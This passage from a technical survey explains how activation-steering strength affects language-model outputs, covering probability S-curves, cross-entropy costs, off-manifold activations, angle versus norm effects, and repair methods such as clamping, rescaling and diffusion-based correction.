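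$$\frac{d\,p_\alpha(z)}{d\alpha} = p_\alpha(z)\,\big(M(z) - \bar M_\alpha\big)$$

where $\bar M_\alpha$ is the average of $M$ under the current probabilities. A token gains as long as its $M$ is above that average and loses once it is below. The average itself keeps climbing, at a rate equal to the variance of $M$, and it runs from the lowest $M$ in the vocabulary to the highest. It therefore passes every token in between exactly once. In the example it reaches 1 at a strength of about 2.1, which is where "happy" peaks. It never passes "ecstatic", which has the highest $M$, and "table" is below it from the start.

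Tokens outside the concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it, because their $M$ is lower. "The" peaks at a strength of about 0.4. Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer that there may be a "sweet spot", a range of strengths in which concept words have gained probability relative to other words but the probability has not yet collapsed onto a few tokens. The example also suggests one way in which stronger steering reduces fluency. English sentences need "The" even though it is unrelated to joy, and its probability falls from 0.60 to 0.09 by a strength of 3.

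The steering strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the prompt. If the text is already joyful enough that the average $M$ starts above 1, the probability of "happy" falls as soon as steering begins. The same strength can therefore be too weak for one prompt and too strong for another. This is a reason to adapt the strength to the input, and *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) collects several rules that do so.

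### The S-curve of the target concept

Individual joyful words rise and fall, but their combined probability only rises. It starts slowly in the table, gains most between strengths of 1 and 2 and then levels off near 1. Let $F$ be the total probability of the concept's tokens. The theory gives

$$\log\frac{F(\alpha)}{1-F(\alpha)} = \log\frac{F(0)}{1-F(0)} + \int_0^\alpha \big(\bar M_{\text{in}}(t) - \bar M_{\text{out}}(t)\big)\,dt$$

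where the two averages of $M$ are taken over tokens inside and outside the concept. The gap between them is always positive, since $M$ is positive inside and at most zero outside, so $F$ can only increase. If the gap were constant, $F$ would follow the standard logistic curve. In the example it varies between about 1.4 and 1.9, so the curve is close to logistic but slightly distorted. The theorem guarantees a steady rise towards a ceiling and leaves the exact shape open.

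Among the other concepts, one whose tokens all have the lowest $M$ values becomes steadily less probable as steering strength increases. The probability of a concept with neither the highest nor the lowest $M$ in the vocabulary falls to zero at both extremes of strength. (The paper's commentary describes this as a return to the unsteered value, but its formula and proof give zero.) An earlier theory by Park and colleagues predicted that the probabilities of unrelated concepts would stay constant. It assumed that concept directions are perpendicular and that the steering vector is the true direction of the concept. Neither assumption holds in general when the steering vector is a difference of means.

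Other researchers have arrived at an S-curve by different routes. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe their analysis as the first of steering strength, but Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, had already derived related bounds. They score behaviour from −1, when every answer is undesired, to +1, when every answer is desired. If steering separates the two kinds of answer clearly enough in the last layer, the score at strength $r$ is at least

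$$\tanh\big(k\,r + \operatorname{artanh} B_0\big)$$

where $B_0$ is the unsteered score and $k$ depends on how clear the separation is. With a starting score of −0.5 and a $k$ of 0.5, a strength of 2.5 guarantees a score of about 0.6. Measurements on Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model, followed curves of this shape. The values of $k$ that fitted them were 0.5 to 3, however, compared with 0.1 to 0.4 when Wolf and colleagues estimated $k$ from the separation itself. The experiment therefore supports the shape of the curve more than its predicted steepness.

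Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat steering as a change in a concept's prior probability, meaning its probability before the model processes the prompt. In their account, each unit of steering strength shifts the concept's log-odds by a fixed amount, which is the special case of a constant gap. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say statements typical of a given persona and measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the theory's predictions correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98.

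The agreement held only at steering strengths between −3 and 3 for three antisocial personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for two nihilistic ones. Outside those ranges the steady relationship broke down, and one model, Phi-4-mini, showed no clear response to steering. Bigelow and colleagues also found that examples of the persona's answers in the prompt shift the log-odds, and that this shift adds to the one from steering. A small increase in strength can therefore flip the behaviour if the prompt has already brought the model close to the midpoint of the curve.

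### The cost in cross-entropy

To measure the damage, Taimeskhanov and colleagues use the cross-entropy on the training data, the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens that actually came next. For small strengths it rises by

$$\Delta\text{CE}(\alpha) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\operatorname{Var}(M)\,\alpha^2$$

with the variance averaged over contexts according to how often they occur. There is no term in $\alpha$ alone because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest cross-entropy it can reach, and the curve is flat at its minimum. The variance appears because only differences in $M$ matter. If every token had the same $M$, steering would multiply all probabilities equally and change nothing.

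In the joy example, $M$ has a mean of −0.17 and a variance of 0.401. At a strength of 0.5, the rule gives a rise of 0.050, close to the exact value of 0.052. At a strength of 3, the rule gives 1.8, well below the exact 2.4. The exact values correspond to a 5% increase in perplexity at 0.5 and an elevenfold increase at 3. At much higher strengths, the rule overestimates the rise because the exact curve straightens into a line. At a strength of 10, the rule gives 20.1, while the exact value is 17.1.

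In these figures, weak steering has a small penalty relative to its gain. Raising the strength from 0 to 0.5 increases the share of joyful words from 0.11 to 0.20, with a penalty of 0.05. Raising it from 2 to 3 increases the share from 0.67 to 0.91, with a penalty of 1.4. The penalty is always relatively small when steering is weak enough, because the gain starts out proportional to the strength and the penalty to its square.

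Wolf and colleagues had reached the same conclusion by assuming instead that steering adds random noise to the logits of answers unrelated to the target behaviour. Their upper limit on the probability of a correct answer also falls with the square of the strength near zero. On exam questions and programming tasks, Llama 2 13B was most accurate with almost no steering, and its accuracy fell roughly quadratically as the strength increased. A strength of 2.5 turned the behaviour score from negative to positive with a moderate loss of correct answers.

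Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering "necessarily degrades global performance". That is true of prediction on the original mix of training text, but part of the rise in cross-entropy is the intended effect. A model steered into fluent, cheerful prose predicts ordinary text less well because ordinary text is less cheerful, and it would presumably predict cheerful text better. Cross-entropy on general text therefore can't distinguish a change of subject or tone from broken grammar.

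### Very large strengths

In the simplified model, growing strength eventually leaves only the token with the highest $M$, and cross-entropy rises without limit. A real transformer behaves differently because it normalises its activations. After steering at layer $\ell$, the logits are

$$y(\alpha) = \text{Norm}\big(h^{(\ell)} + \alpha v + R(\alpha)\big)\,W^\top$$

where $R(\alpha)$ is the sum of everything the later layers add. Each of those layers normalises its input first, so its contribution stays within fixed bounds however large $\alpha$ becomes. Only $\alpha v$ keeps growing. After the final normalisation, the result approaches $\text{Norm}(v)\,W^\top$, which contains nothing from the prompt.

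For example, suppose each activation has only two numbers and the steering vector $v$ is (2, 0). Two prompts produce the activations (0, 4) and (−3, 1), which point in clearly different directions. Steering at a strength of 100 adds $100v$ to each, giving (200, 4) and (197, 1). Both now point within about one degree of $v$, and normalisation removes the difference in length.

As steering strength increases, the next-token distribution approaches a fixed distribution, which may still spread across several words. If the developer steers every position, each new token comes from nearly the same distribution whatever precedes it, so the output is a string of words related to the concept, without sentence structure. Cross-entropy stops rising because the distribution no longer changes.

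### Tests on eleven models

The eleven models, all small by current standards, range from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. The others are three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, two smaller versions of Qwen 3, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered towards 12 concepts, including character traits such as joy, evil and sycophancy, and topics such as mathematics and medicine. For each vector, they averaged activations over 500 texts with the concept and 500 without. The texts without the concept either expressed its opposite or were the model's own output from an empty prompt.

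Individual tokens rose and fell in probability across models and concepts. For a fixed prompt, the researchers plotted the eight tokens most likely at a strength of 200. Most had peaked at lower strengths, and a few kept rising. The pattern also appeared with only ten texts per set, with negative texts about the opposite concept, and when they steered only the last token of the prompt. When they steered at middle and late layers, the leading tokens usually fitted the concept. For joy, these included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and for mathematics, "algebra" and "geometric".

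The list for lying included "thieves", "truth" and "absurd". These words are about lying, and a model can use them without making a false statement. A vector for a behaviour may therefore partly encode the behaviour as a topic. A test that looks for related words would not detect this.

The theory was less successful at predicting which tokens would dominate at high strength. Those tokens generally had the most extreme $M$ only when the researchers steered the final layer. When they steered an earlier layer, the later layers transformed the change before it reached the logits, and the simplified model has nothing corresponding to those later layers.

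Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text followed the predictions closely. In every model, it rose as steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off at large strengths. Steering towards evil also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

The S-curve had the weakest support. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe the prediction as "more often true than false" and report several kinds of departure:

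- Steering at early layers gave erratic curves, and Llama 2 was less consistent than other models.
- Lying and other difficult concepts gave less regular curves than easy ones such as joy.
- At some layers and strengths, the most likely token was a hyphen or a full stop. The output then degenerated into punctuation, and the concept became less frequent even though the steering was stronger.
- With Gemma 3 1B steered towards evil, the curve rose early, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge model had wrongly counted as evil.

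A stricter judging prompt, with examples of words that should not count, removed most of the false early rise. But the researchers wrote this prompt after seeing the problem, so the improved curve is weaker evidence than one they had predicted. Three judge models trained to follow instructions gave similar curves, while a small one without that training was unreliable.

The judging rule also counted any word linked to the concept, even in a text that made no sense. A high score at large strengths therefore shows only that concept words are present, and the text may be unusable. At small strengths, sampling hides changes in probability. If a concept's probability rises a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a few hundred samples will almost certainly still not include it.

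### Choosing a strength in two steps

Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose a two-step procedure based on these results. The developer first looks for $\alpha_\star$, the largest strength at which the model has not clearly degenerated. Signs of degeneration are that a few tokens hold most of the probability or that the output hardly depends on the prompt. The developer then searches between 0 and $\alpha_\star$ for the strength that gives the most concept presence within a quality budget, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy.

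In the joy example, a developer might rule out any strength at which "ecstatic" takes more than half the probability. That puts $\alpha_\star$ at about 2.7. If the budget is a rise of 0.2, the quadratic rule gives a limit of

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.2}{0.401}} \approx 1.0$$

and the exact limit is 0.95, where joyful words have a combined probability of 0.31. The budget, which the developer has to choose, decides the outcome here, and the first step only shortens the search. The quadratic rule saves some work, since doubling a small strength should roughly quadruple its cost, and one measurement can predict others nearby.

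Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure still needs a search, and they did not compare it with a grid search over strengths. A cross-entropy budget also counts intended changes as damage. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) instead sets an upper limit on strength by keeping activations within their normal range for the target texts.

### Mixed concepts and longer texts

Real text mixes concepts, and many words belong to several. "Cold" can describe weather, illness or cruelty. Some concepts, such as lying or refusing a request, have no fixed vocabulary. Without the assumption of separate concepts, a target word can have a negative $M$ and an unrelated word a positive one. The concept's total probability then might not rise, and unrelated words may peak after related ones. The rise and fall of single-token probabilities and the quadratic cost would still hold, because they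 require only a linear output and perfect training. This may partly explain why the experiments supported those two predictions better than the S-curve.

The theory also covers only one token at a time, so it leaves out the feedback through which one poor choice affects later tokens. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) models this feedback for text generation in general, adding the error at each step to the drift so far. Even without feedback, if steering gives each token a 1% chance of derailing the text, a 300-token passage has a 95% chance of going wrong somewhere. Wolf and colleagues extend their bounds to longer answers by applying them at every step, so their assumptions must hold at each one.

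A strength that looks safe for the next token may therefore be too high for a whole page. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) reports that constant steering makes text repetitive, and counters this by starting with a high strength and reducing it as the text continues. *VERS* (2026) found little accumulated damage in reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps. Repetition fell over the course of the steered answers, and altered entries in the cache had very little effect on later tokens. But VERS steers only at paragraph breaks, about 3–5% of all tokens, so the result may not apply to steering at every token.

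## Why large interventions damage text: the size, angle and normal range of activations

The lookup-table model has no layers above the point of steering, so it leaves out what those layers do with an altered activation. In a transformer, the layers above that point learned to process the activations that ordinary text produces. Strong steering can feed them vectors unlike any that occurred in training, which they never learned to process. Many researchers think this is why strongly steered text breaks down.

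### The activation manifold

Ordinary text produces activations in only a small part of the available space. The numbers in an activation vector, of which there might be 4,096, depend on one another, much as height and weight do in people. Some people are 1.9 metres tall and some weigh 20 kilograms, but no one is both that tall and that light. The activation manifold is the set of combinations that occur, which researchers picture as a thin, curved surface inside a much larger space. An activation far from this surface is "off-manifold", even if each of its numbers is within the usual range.

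*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of how combining parts of two natural activations can produce one outside the natural range. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin, so that $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is about $1.41r$ from the centre and so outside the disc.

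Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, a paper at the computational linguistics conference ACL by a different team from the one behind self-detoxification, state the account as two assumptions. The first is that for inputs the model handles well, the activation $h$ at a given layer is almost always close to a manifold $\mathcal{M}$:

$$\Pr\big[d(h,\mathcal{M}) \le \epsilon\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

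Here $d$ is distance, and $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are small numbers. The second assumption is that later layers process an activation less reliably the further it is from $\mathcal{M}$, and that stronger steering moves activations further away on average.

### Preference and utility

To test the account, Xu and colleagues separate the wish for a concept from the ability to write a valid answer. For each prompt they take two prepared answers, one that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. They then compute the probabilities $P_+$ and $P_-$ that the model gives to the two answers:

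$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P_+}{P_-}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{P_+ + P_-}{1 - P_+ - P_-}$$

For example, if the two probabilities are 0.02 and 0.005, preference is 1.39 and utility is −3.66. If steering changes them to 0.008 and 0.0001, preference rises to 4.38 and utility falls to −4.81. The positive answer is now more likely relative to the negative one, but both have become less likely.

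Utility in this sense measures fluency only indirectly. A steered model that moved its probability to a third, equally good review would lose utility without writing any worse. The separation also assumes that a model's tendency towards a concept is independent of its ability to answer well.

Xu and colleagues measured both quantities on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B while varying the strength of three kinds of intervention: steering vectors, direct changes to one weight matrix, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to a weight matrix. All three add something to the activation, but a steering vector adds the same amount whatever the input, while the other two add an amount that depends on it.

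The curves had similar shapes for all three. Preference rose almost linearly at small strengths, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction, then also levelled off. In some cases, weak steering raised utility slightly above its unsteered value.

Xu and colleagues explain both curves with one decay factor. With $\alpha$ for the strength, it is

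$$D(\alpha) = \left(1 + \frac{(\alpha-\alpha_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the manifold, $L$ sets how far it can move before reliability drops, and $p$ sets how fast the drop is. They model utility as $\beta_u D(\alpha) + b_u$ and preference as $(a\alpha + \beta_p)D(\alpha) + b_p$. The term $a\alpha$ is the direct push towards the concept, which weakens as $D$ falls. Suppose $\alpha_0$ is 0, $L$ is 4, $p$ is 1, $a$ is 2 and the two constants in the preference formula are 0. At strengths of 1, 2 and 4, $D$ is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and preference is 1.6, 2.0 and 1.6. Past a certain point, then, stronger steering loses both control and quality.

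The fitted curves explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings. But $\alpha_0$, $L$ and $p$ take separate values for positive and negative strengths, which gives the utility curve eight adjustable parameters and the preference curve nine. Many smooth curves with that many parameters would fit. When Xu and colleagues fitted the curves on training prompts and applied them to new ones, the curves for steering vectors still predicted fairly well on average, but some of those for weight changes did worse than a flat line at the average. Most importantly, the distance from the manifold is inferred from the shape of the curves, not measured separately.

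### A training objective that protects utility

Xu and colleagues used the analysis to design a training objective called SPLIT. It leaves the model's existing weights alone and trains the intervention, for instance a steering vector, to minimise

$$\lambda_+ \mathcal{L}_+ + \lambda_- \mathcal{L}_- + w\,\max\big(0,\; \theta - (\mathcal{L}_- - \mathcal{L}_+)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_+$ and $\mathcal{L}_-$ are the negative log-probabilities of the two answers. The first two terms keep both answers likely, which protects utility. The difference $\mathcal{L}_- - \mathcal{L}_+$ is the preference, so the last term pushes it upwards until it reaches the margin $\theta$ and then stops. With a margin of 3, a preference of 1.39 incurs a penalty of $1.61w$, and a preference of 4 incurs none.

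AxBench is a public benchmark of concepts for steering. A judge model scored concept presence, instruction following and fluency from 0 to 2, and the table gives the harmonic mean of the three scores for steering vectors. RePS is an earlier training objective based on preferences between answers.

| Vector | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Difference of means | 1.06 | 1.00 |
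| Trained with RePS | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Trained with SPLIT | 1.65 | 1.65 |

Most of the improvement comes from training the vector, and much less comes from the choice of objective. The test set had ten concepts with eight prompts each, so SPLIT's 0.01 advantage on Qwen is negligible. With weight changes and LoRA on Gemma, SPLIT scored slightly below RePS. SPLIT's objective also contains no term for distance from the manifold, so its success only weakly supports the account that inspired it.

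### Adding a vector changes both angle and length

Adding a steering vector turns an activation towards the concept and usually lengthens it. Take a steering vector $s$ of length one that points along the first coordinate, and two activations perpendicular to it.

| Before | Strength | After | Length | Cosine similarity with $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | 3 | (3, 4) | 4 → 5 | 0.60 |
| (0, 4) | 12 | (12, 4) | 4 → 12.6 | 0.95 |
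| (0, 12) | 3 | (3, 12) | 12 → 12.4 | 0.24 |
| (0, 12) | 12 | (12, 12) | 12 → 17.0 | 0.71 |

A strength of 3 turns the short activation by 37 degrees and the long one by 14, so the same strength is a much larger intervention on some tokens than on others. As strength grows, the activation's direction approaches that of the steering vector, while its length keeps increasing.

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) studied the two changes separately in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. ("Norm" means a vector's length.) They first trained simple classifiers to recognise truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from activations. On film-review sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the classifier was 92.5% accurate with the full activation, 92.4% with the length removed and 53.4% with only the length.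 Results on the other models and datasets were similar, so nearly all the information about these concepts is in the direction.

They then turned every activation to a chosen cosine similarity with the steering vector and multiplied its original length by a chosen factor. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia passages with steering switched on, as a multiple of the unsteered value:

| Cosine similarity | Length × 0.9 | Length × 1.0 | Length × 1.1 | Length × 1.2 |
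|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

Angle has a much larger effect than length. Rotating activations further, from a cosine similarity of 0.3 to 0.7, raised perplexity almost ninetyfold at the original length and reduced the gain on the concept tasks from 6.0 to 3.5 percentage points. Length mattered mainly when the rotation was already large. At a similarity of 0.7, making activations 20% longer cut perplexity by nearly half, and did so in all 70 comparisons, while the concept results changed by less than 2.5 points across all the lengths. The best length may be greater than 1.2 times the original, which was the largest tested.

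Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer vector has more room for both the concept and the rest of the context. This is hard to reconcile with the normalisation before each block, which removes most differences in length. Scaling the whole vector also leaves the proportions within it unchanged. However, a longer steered vector does make the additions from later layers relatively smaller. If those layers respond badly to an unusual direction, the extra length would dilute their response, but this explanation is also untested.

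In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) made random changes of equal size to either the angle or the length of activations in eight middle layers of Pythia-410M, a small research model. The activations were typically 15 to 25 long. A displacement of 1 raised the cross-entropy by 0.368 when it changed the angle and by 0.009 when it changed the length. The increase was about 43 times as large for angle as for length, but this ratio fell to 5.4 at a displacement of 5 and 1.4 at 20.

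Grammar showed the opposite pattern. At a displacement of 5, changing the angle lowered accuracy on subject–verb agreement from 89.5% to 87.9%, while changing the length lowered it to 69.1%. A model can therefore keep a reasonable average loss while making more grammatical errors.

These ratios depend on the architecture. Pythia uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of a vector's numbers and then rescales them. In TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm and only rescales, small changes of length raised the loss about five times as much as changes of angle. Llama and Qwen models also use RMSNorm, so the ratio of 43 should not be applied to them. It is unclear why Aparin and Gaintseva found so little effect of length at small angles in these models. Part of the reason may be that they altered one layer, about three quarters of the way up, whereas Vardhan and Teja altered eight.

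### Restoring the original length

The simplest repair rescales the steered activation to its original length:

$$y = \lVert x\rVert\,\frac{x+\alpha s}{\lVert x+\alpha s\rVert}$$

In the example, steering changes (0, 4) to (12, 4), and rescaling then changes it to about (3.8, 1.3). Rescaling restores the original length of 4, but it also shrinks the part unrelated to the concept from 4 to about 1.3.

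Aparin and Gaintseva found that rescaling made little difference to the control or perplexity of ordinary additive steering. Spherical steering, which keeps each activation's length and rotates it to a set cosine similarity with the steering vector, gave the best concept results at a similarity of 0.5. At high similarities, its perplexity was much worse than that of an additive version that reached the same angle without rescaling. At a similarity of 0.7, the additive version makes an activation that starts perpendicular to the steering vector 40% longer, so the result agrees with the table above.

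Natural activations vary in length. Across generated tokens, the standard deviation of the length was 11–16% of the average in the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, 21% in Gemma-2-9B and 90% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Restoring a steered activation to its original length can still leave its direction far outside the normal range.

### Clamping the projection

A second repair limits how far an activation extends along the steering vector. This extent is the projection $s \cdot h$, which for a vector $s$ of length one is a single number. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) gives the two forms of the rule, a floor and a ceiling at a threshold $\tau$:

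$$h \leftarrow h + \max(0,\ \tau - s\cdot h)\,s \qquad\text{or}\qquad h \leftarrow h - \max(0,\ s\cdot h - \tau)\,s$$

A floor of 2 on the first coordinate changes (0.5, 4) to (2, 4) and leaves (3, 4) unchanged. Adding a vector would move both by the same amount, even though (3, 4) is already above the floor.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues (2026) keep chat models in their usual assistant role with a floor on activation projections. They set the floor at the 25th percentile of projections from 912,000 responses, some in the default role and some in other characters. This is also roughly where the average default response lies. They had to clamp several layers at once to get a useful effect.

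The clamping floor depends on the data used to set it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that floors calibrated on English do not transfer to other languages. The normal projection in another language can lie below the English floor, so clamping to that floor can alter activations that were already normal.

Clamping also controls only one direction, so an activation can have a normal projection onto that direction and still be abnormal as a whole. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a clamp for fluency, which pulls an activation back when steering lowers its cosine similarity with a direction for coherent English below a set floor. In-Distribution Steering, covered in the next section, limits the steering strength instead.

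### Passing the activation through a generative model

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to model normal activations. Their generative latent prior (GLP) is a diffusion model, which learns to recover real data from noisy versions of it. They trained it on a billion residual-stream activations that Llama models produced while processing web text.

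In training, the software mixes a real activation $z_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in a proportion $t$ between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the difference $\epsilon - z_0$:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

If one number in the activation is 1, the noise is −1 and $t$ is 0.5, then the mixture is 0 and the difference is −2. Subtracting half the difference from the mixture gives 1, the original value. The network isn't given the original, so it has to predict the difference based on how real activations are usually distributed.

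During generation, the repair works as follows:

1. The software adds the steering vector to the activation.
2. It standardises each number using the mean and spread of normal activations.
3. It mixes the result with an equal proportion of random noise ($t = 0.5$).
4. GLP removes the noise gradually, on a schedule of 20 steps from $t = 0.5$ to $t = 0$.
5. The software reverses the standardisation and passes the activation to the next layer.

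The noise hides fine detail, including much of what steering made abnormal, but leaves the broad direction towards the concept largely intact. GLP then fills in detail typical of real activations. Adding more noise allows a stronger correction but preserves less of the original.

Luo and colleagues tested the GLP repair on 500 sparse autoencoder features, three character traits and sentiment. In each test, it gave higher concept scores at the same fluency. They report this gain as curves rather than a single number, but some of their examples show how much stronger the steering could be at equal fluency. Steering towards an evil persona gave a fluency of 34 out of 100 at a strength of 2.0 without GLP and 3.0 with it. For positive sentiment, fluency was equal at strengths of 1.2 times the average activation length without GLP and 1.6 times with it. The concept score may not increase as much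 as the strength, because GLP may remove part of the steering.

The GLP repair helped most when the steering vector was longer than the average activation. Passing unsteered activations through GLP raised the language model's loss slightly, by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions.

More fluent text did not always mean that the model did the task. In one example, the model was asked to solve a cubic equation while being steered with a feature that represented proper nouns and dates. Without GLP, it listed meaningless answer options. With GLP, it wrote readable sentences about an invented history of the equation but still didn't solve it. GLP processes each token's activation separately, without access to the prompt, so it can produce a typical activation that is wrong for the context.

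### Does leaving the manifold cause the damage?

The curves from Xu and colleagues show that utility falls as strength rises. The manifold account predicts this, but other explanations would too. Steering raises cross-entropy even in the lookup-table model, which has no later layers to receive an abnormal activation. Some of the damage from steering, especially at low strengths, can therefore be explained without the manifold account.

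Experiments that change an activation's position while keeping the steering fixed are more informative. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) applied the same steering with and without safeguards that keep activations close to the normal range, and fluency was better with them. The GLP results also support the view that leaving the normal range damages text, particularly because versions trained with more computation, which model normal activations more accurately, gave better steering. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026), a model whose later layers can discard unusual components lost fluency more slowly than a standard model as steering strength rose. Its highest concept score was about 0.23, compared with 0.18 for the standard model.

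Another approach is to steer along the manifold. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares steering in a straight line with steering along a fitted curve, using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along the curve moved the model's answers smoothly through neighbouring concepts in order, while the straight path produced output patterns far from natural ones.

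None of these interventions changes distance alone. GLP may also improve fluency by pulling activations towards common, easily continued text, and architectures differ in many other ways. Aparin and Gaintseva come closer to isolating the effect of position. They kept the activation's length and its cosine similarity with the steering vector constant and rotated only the remaining part. A rotation of 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, raised perplexity by 22–23%. This shows that the rest of the activation affects perplexity even when the steering is equally strong.

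In the same experiment, turning activations towards directions in which they naturally vary a lot raised perplexity by 32–43%, compared with 15–21% for random directions. This is evidence against distance from the manifold being the main cause of damage, because the high-variance directions should then have been safer. They probably did more damage because they carry information about the context, which the turn overwrote. Each figure averages only two tests, so this evidence is tentative.

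Activations can also leave the manifold harmlessly. If the next computation uses only the first coordinate, changing (2, 5) to (2, 105) has no effect on the output. Grant and colleagues found that three common types of intervention, including one based on a difference of means, moved activations outside their natural distribution while the model's behaviour remained accurate. In the length experiments, making strongly rotated activations 20% longer than their natural length reduced the damage. Distance alone is therefore a poor predictor of harm, and how the later layers respond to the direction of the change matters more.

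Some of those responses are hard to detect in the output. Grant and colleagues show in small artificial networks that an abnormal activation can produce the expected behaviour through a pathway the network does not normally use, or change behaviour only in situations the test does not cover. They leave open how to recognise such cases in general. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses this problem and notes that researchers don't know which successful interventions in a real network worked for the right reason.

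## Steering some tokens and leaving others alone

Steering every token at a fixed strength also affects tokens that already have the desired property and tokens where it would be out of place. Several methods therefore steer only some tokens, or steer some more strongly than others, but they differ in which tokens they choose.

### Position-dependent weights

Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, blamed the loss of fluency on control applied at the wrong positions. They studied four control methods on GPT-2 Medium, each of which uses the same control weight $\lambda$ at every position. Plug and Play changes activations, while the other three reweight the output probabilities.

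One of their examples again uses the prompt "The potato", steered towards the military. With a weight of 0.09, Plug and Play produced sensible text until it reached "one of the world's first". GPT-2's most likely next words there concerned crops and food, but the steered model gave "war" a higher probability. The text then called the potato a weapon and broke down into "war war for war".

Their remedy, CAT-PAW, changes the weight from position to position. In its simpler version, $W$ is a list of words for the attribute, $p_t(w)$ is the unsteered probability of word $w$ at position $t$, and $\tau$ is a threshold:

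$$\lambda_t = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{w\in W} p_t(w)$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.09 and $\tau$ is 0.1. If military words have a combined probability of 0.005 after "the world's first", the weight there drops from 0.09 to 0.0045. If they have a combined probability of 0.2 after "the British", the weight doubles to 0.18. In the published example, the text generated with CAT-PAW describes the potato as one of the first "major crops" and mentions the British navy a sentence later.

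To test steering toward positive sentiment, Gu and colleagues generated 50 texts from each of two gloomy openings, "My dog died" and "The food is awful", at a range of weights. For every 10-point gain in the probability that a classifier rated the text positive, perplexity rose by about 14 points with Plug and Play alone and about 6 with the word-list version of CAT-PAW. Average perplexity was 40.7 with Plug and Play alone and 28.3 with CAT-PAW, at almost the same average positivity. Human fluency ratings at the best setting improved modestly, from 2.73 to 3.03 out of 5.

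For toxicity the rule is reversed, so control is strongest where toxic words are likely. Average toxicity fell from 50% to 44% and perplexity from 30.6 to 21.9, but this test also used only two openings.

Word lists are a weak point of the method. "Tank" and "company" count as military words even in a text about fish or business, and Gu and colleagues found military topics harder to control for this reason. They also trained a small network to predict where attribute words belong, but it generally did worse than the list. Neither version ensures that the attribute suits the prompt. For example, one output said the dog had died "in a beautiful, easy-going way".

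### Choosing tokens at random

Stochastic Token Steering makes no attempt to find suitable positions. At each token, the software adds the steering vector with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves the activation alone:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + m_t\,\alpha v, \qquad m_t \sim \text{Bernoulli}(p)$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Stochastic Block Steering draws this value once per text and steers the whole opening window (32 or 64 tokens) if it is 1, or nothing if it is 0.

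*A Coin Flip Per Token* tested both methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, with a direction that combined ten sparse autoencoder features. The tasks were to make continuations of highly toxic prompts less toxic and to make continuations of neutral text fearful or sad. The researchers chose $\alpha$ for steering at every token and kept it constant while they varied $p$.

On Llama, steering half the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction of full steering. The emotions needed more intervention, and it took 70% of the tokens to achieve over 75% of the full effect. The results for Gemma show the same difference:

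| Tokens actually steered | Reduction in toxicity score | Gain in fear score |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 71% | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

The effect on toxicity levels off early, while the effect on fear keeps growing. The S-curve may explain this. If full steering had already reached the flat upper part of the curve for toxicity, removing half of it would weaken the effect only slightly. For fear, full steering may still have been on the steep part, where removing half would weaken the effect more.

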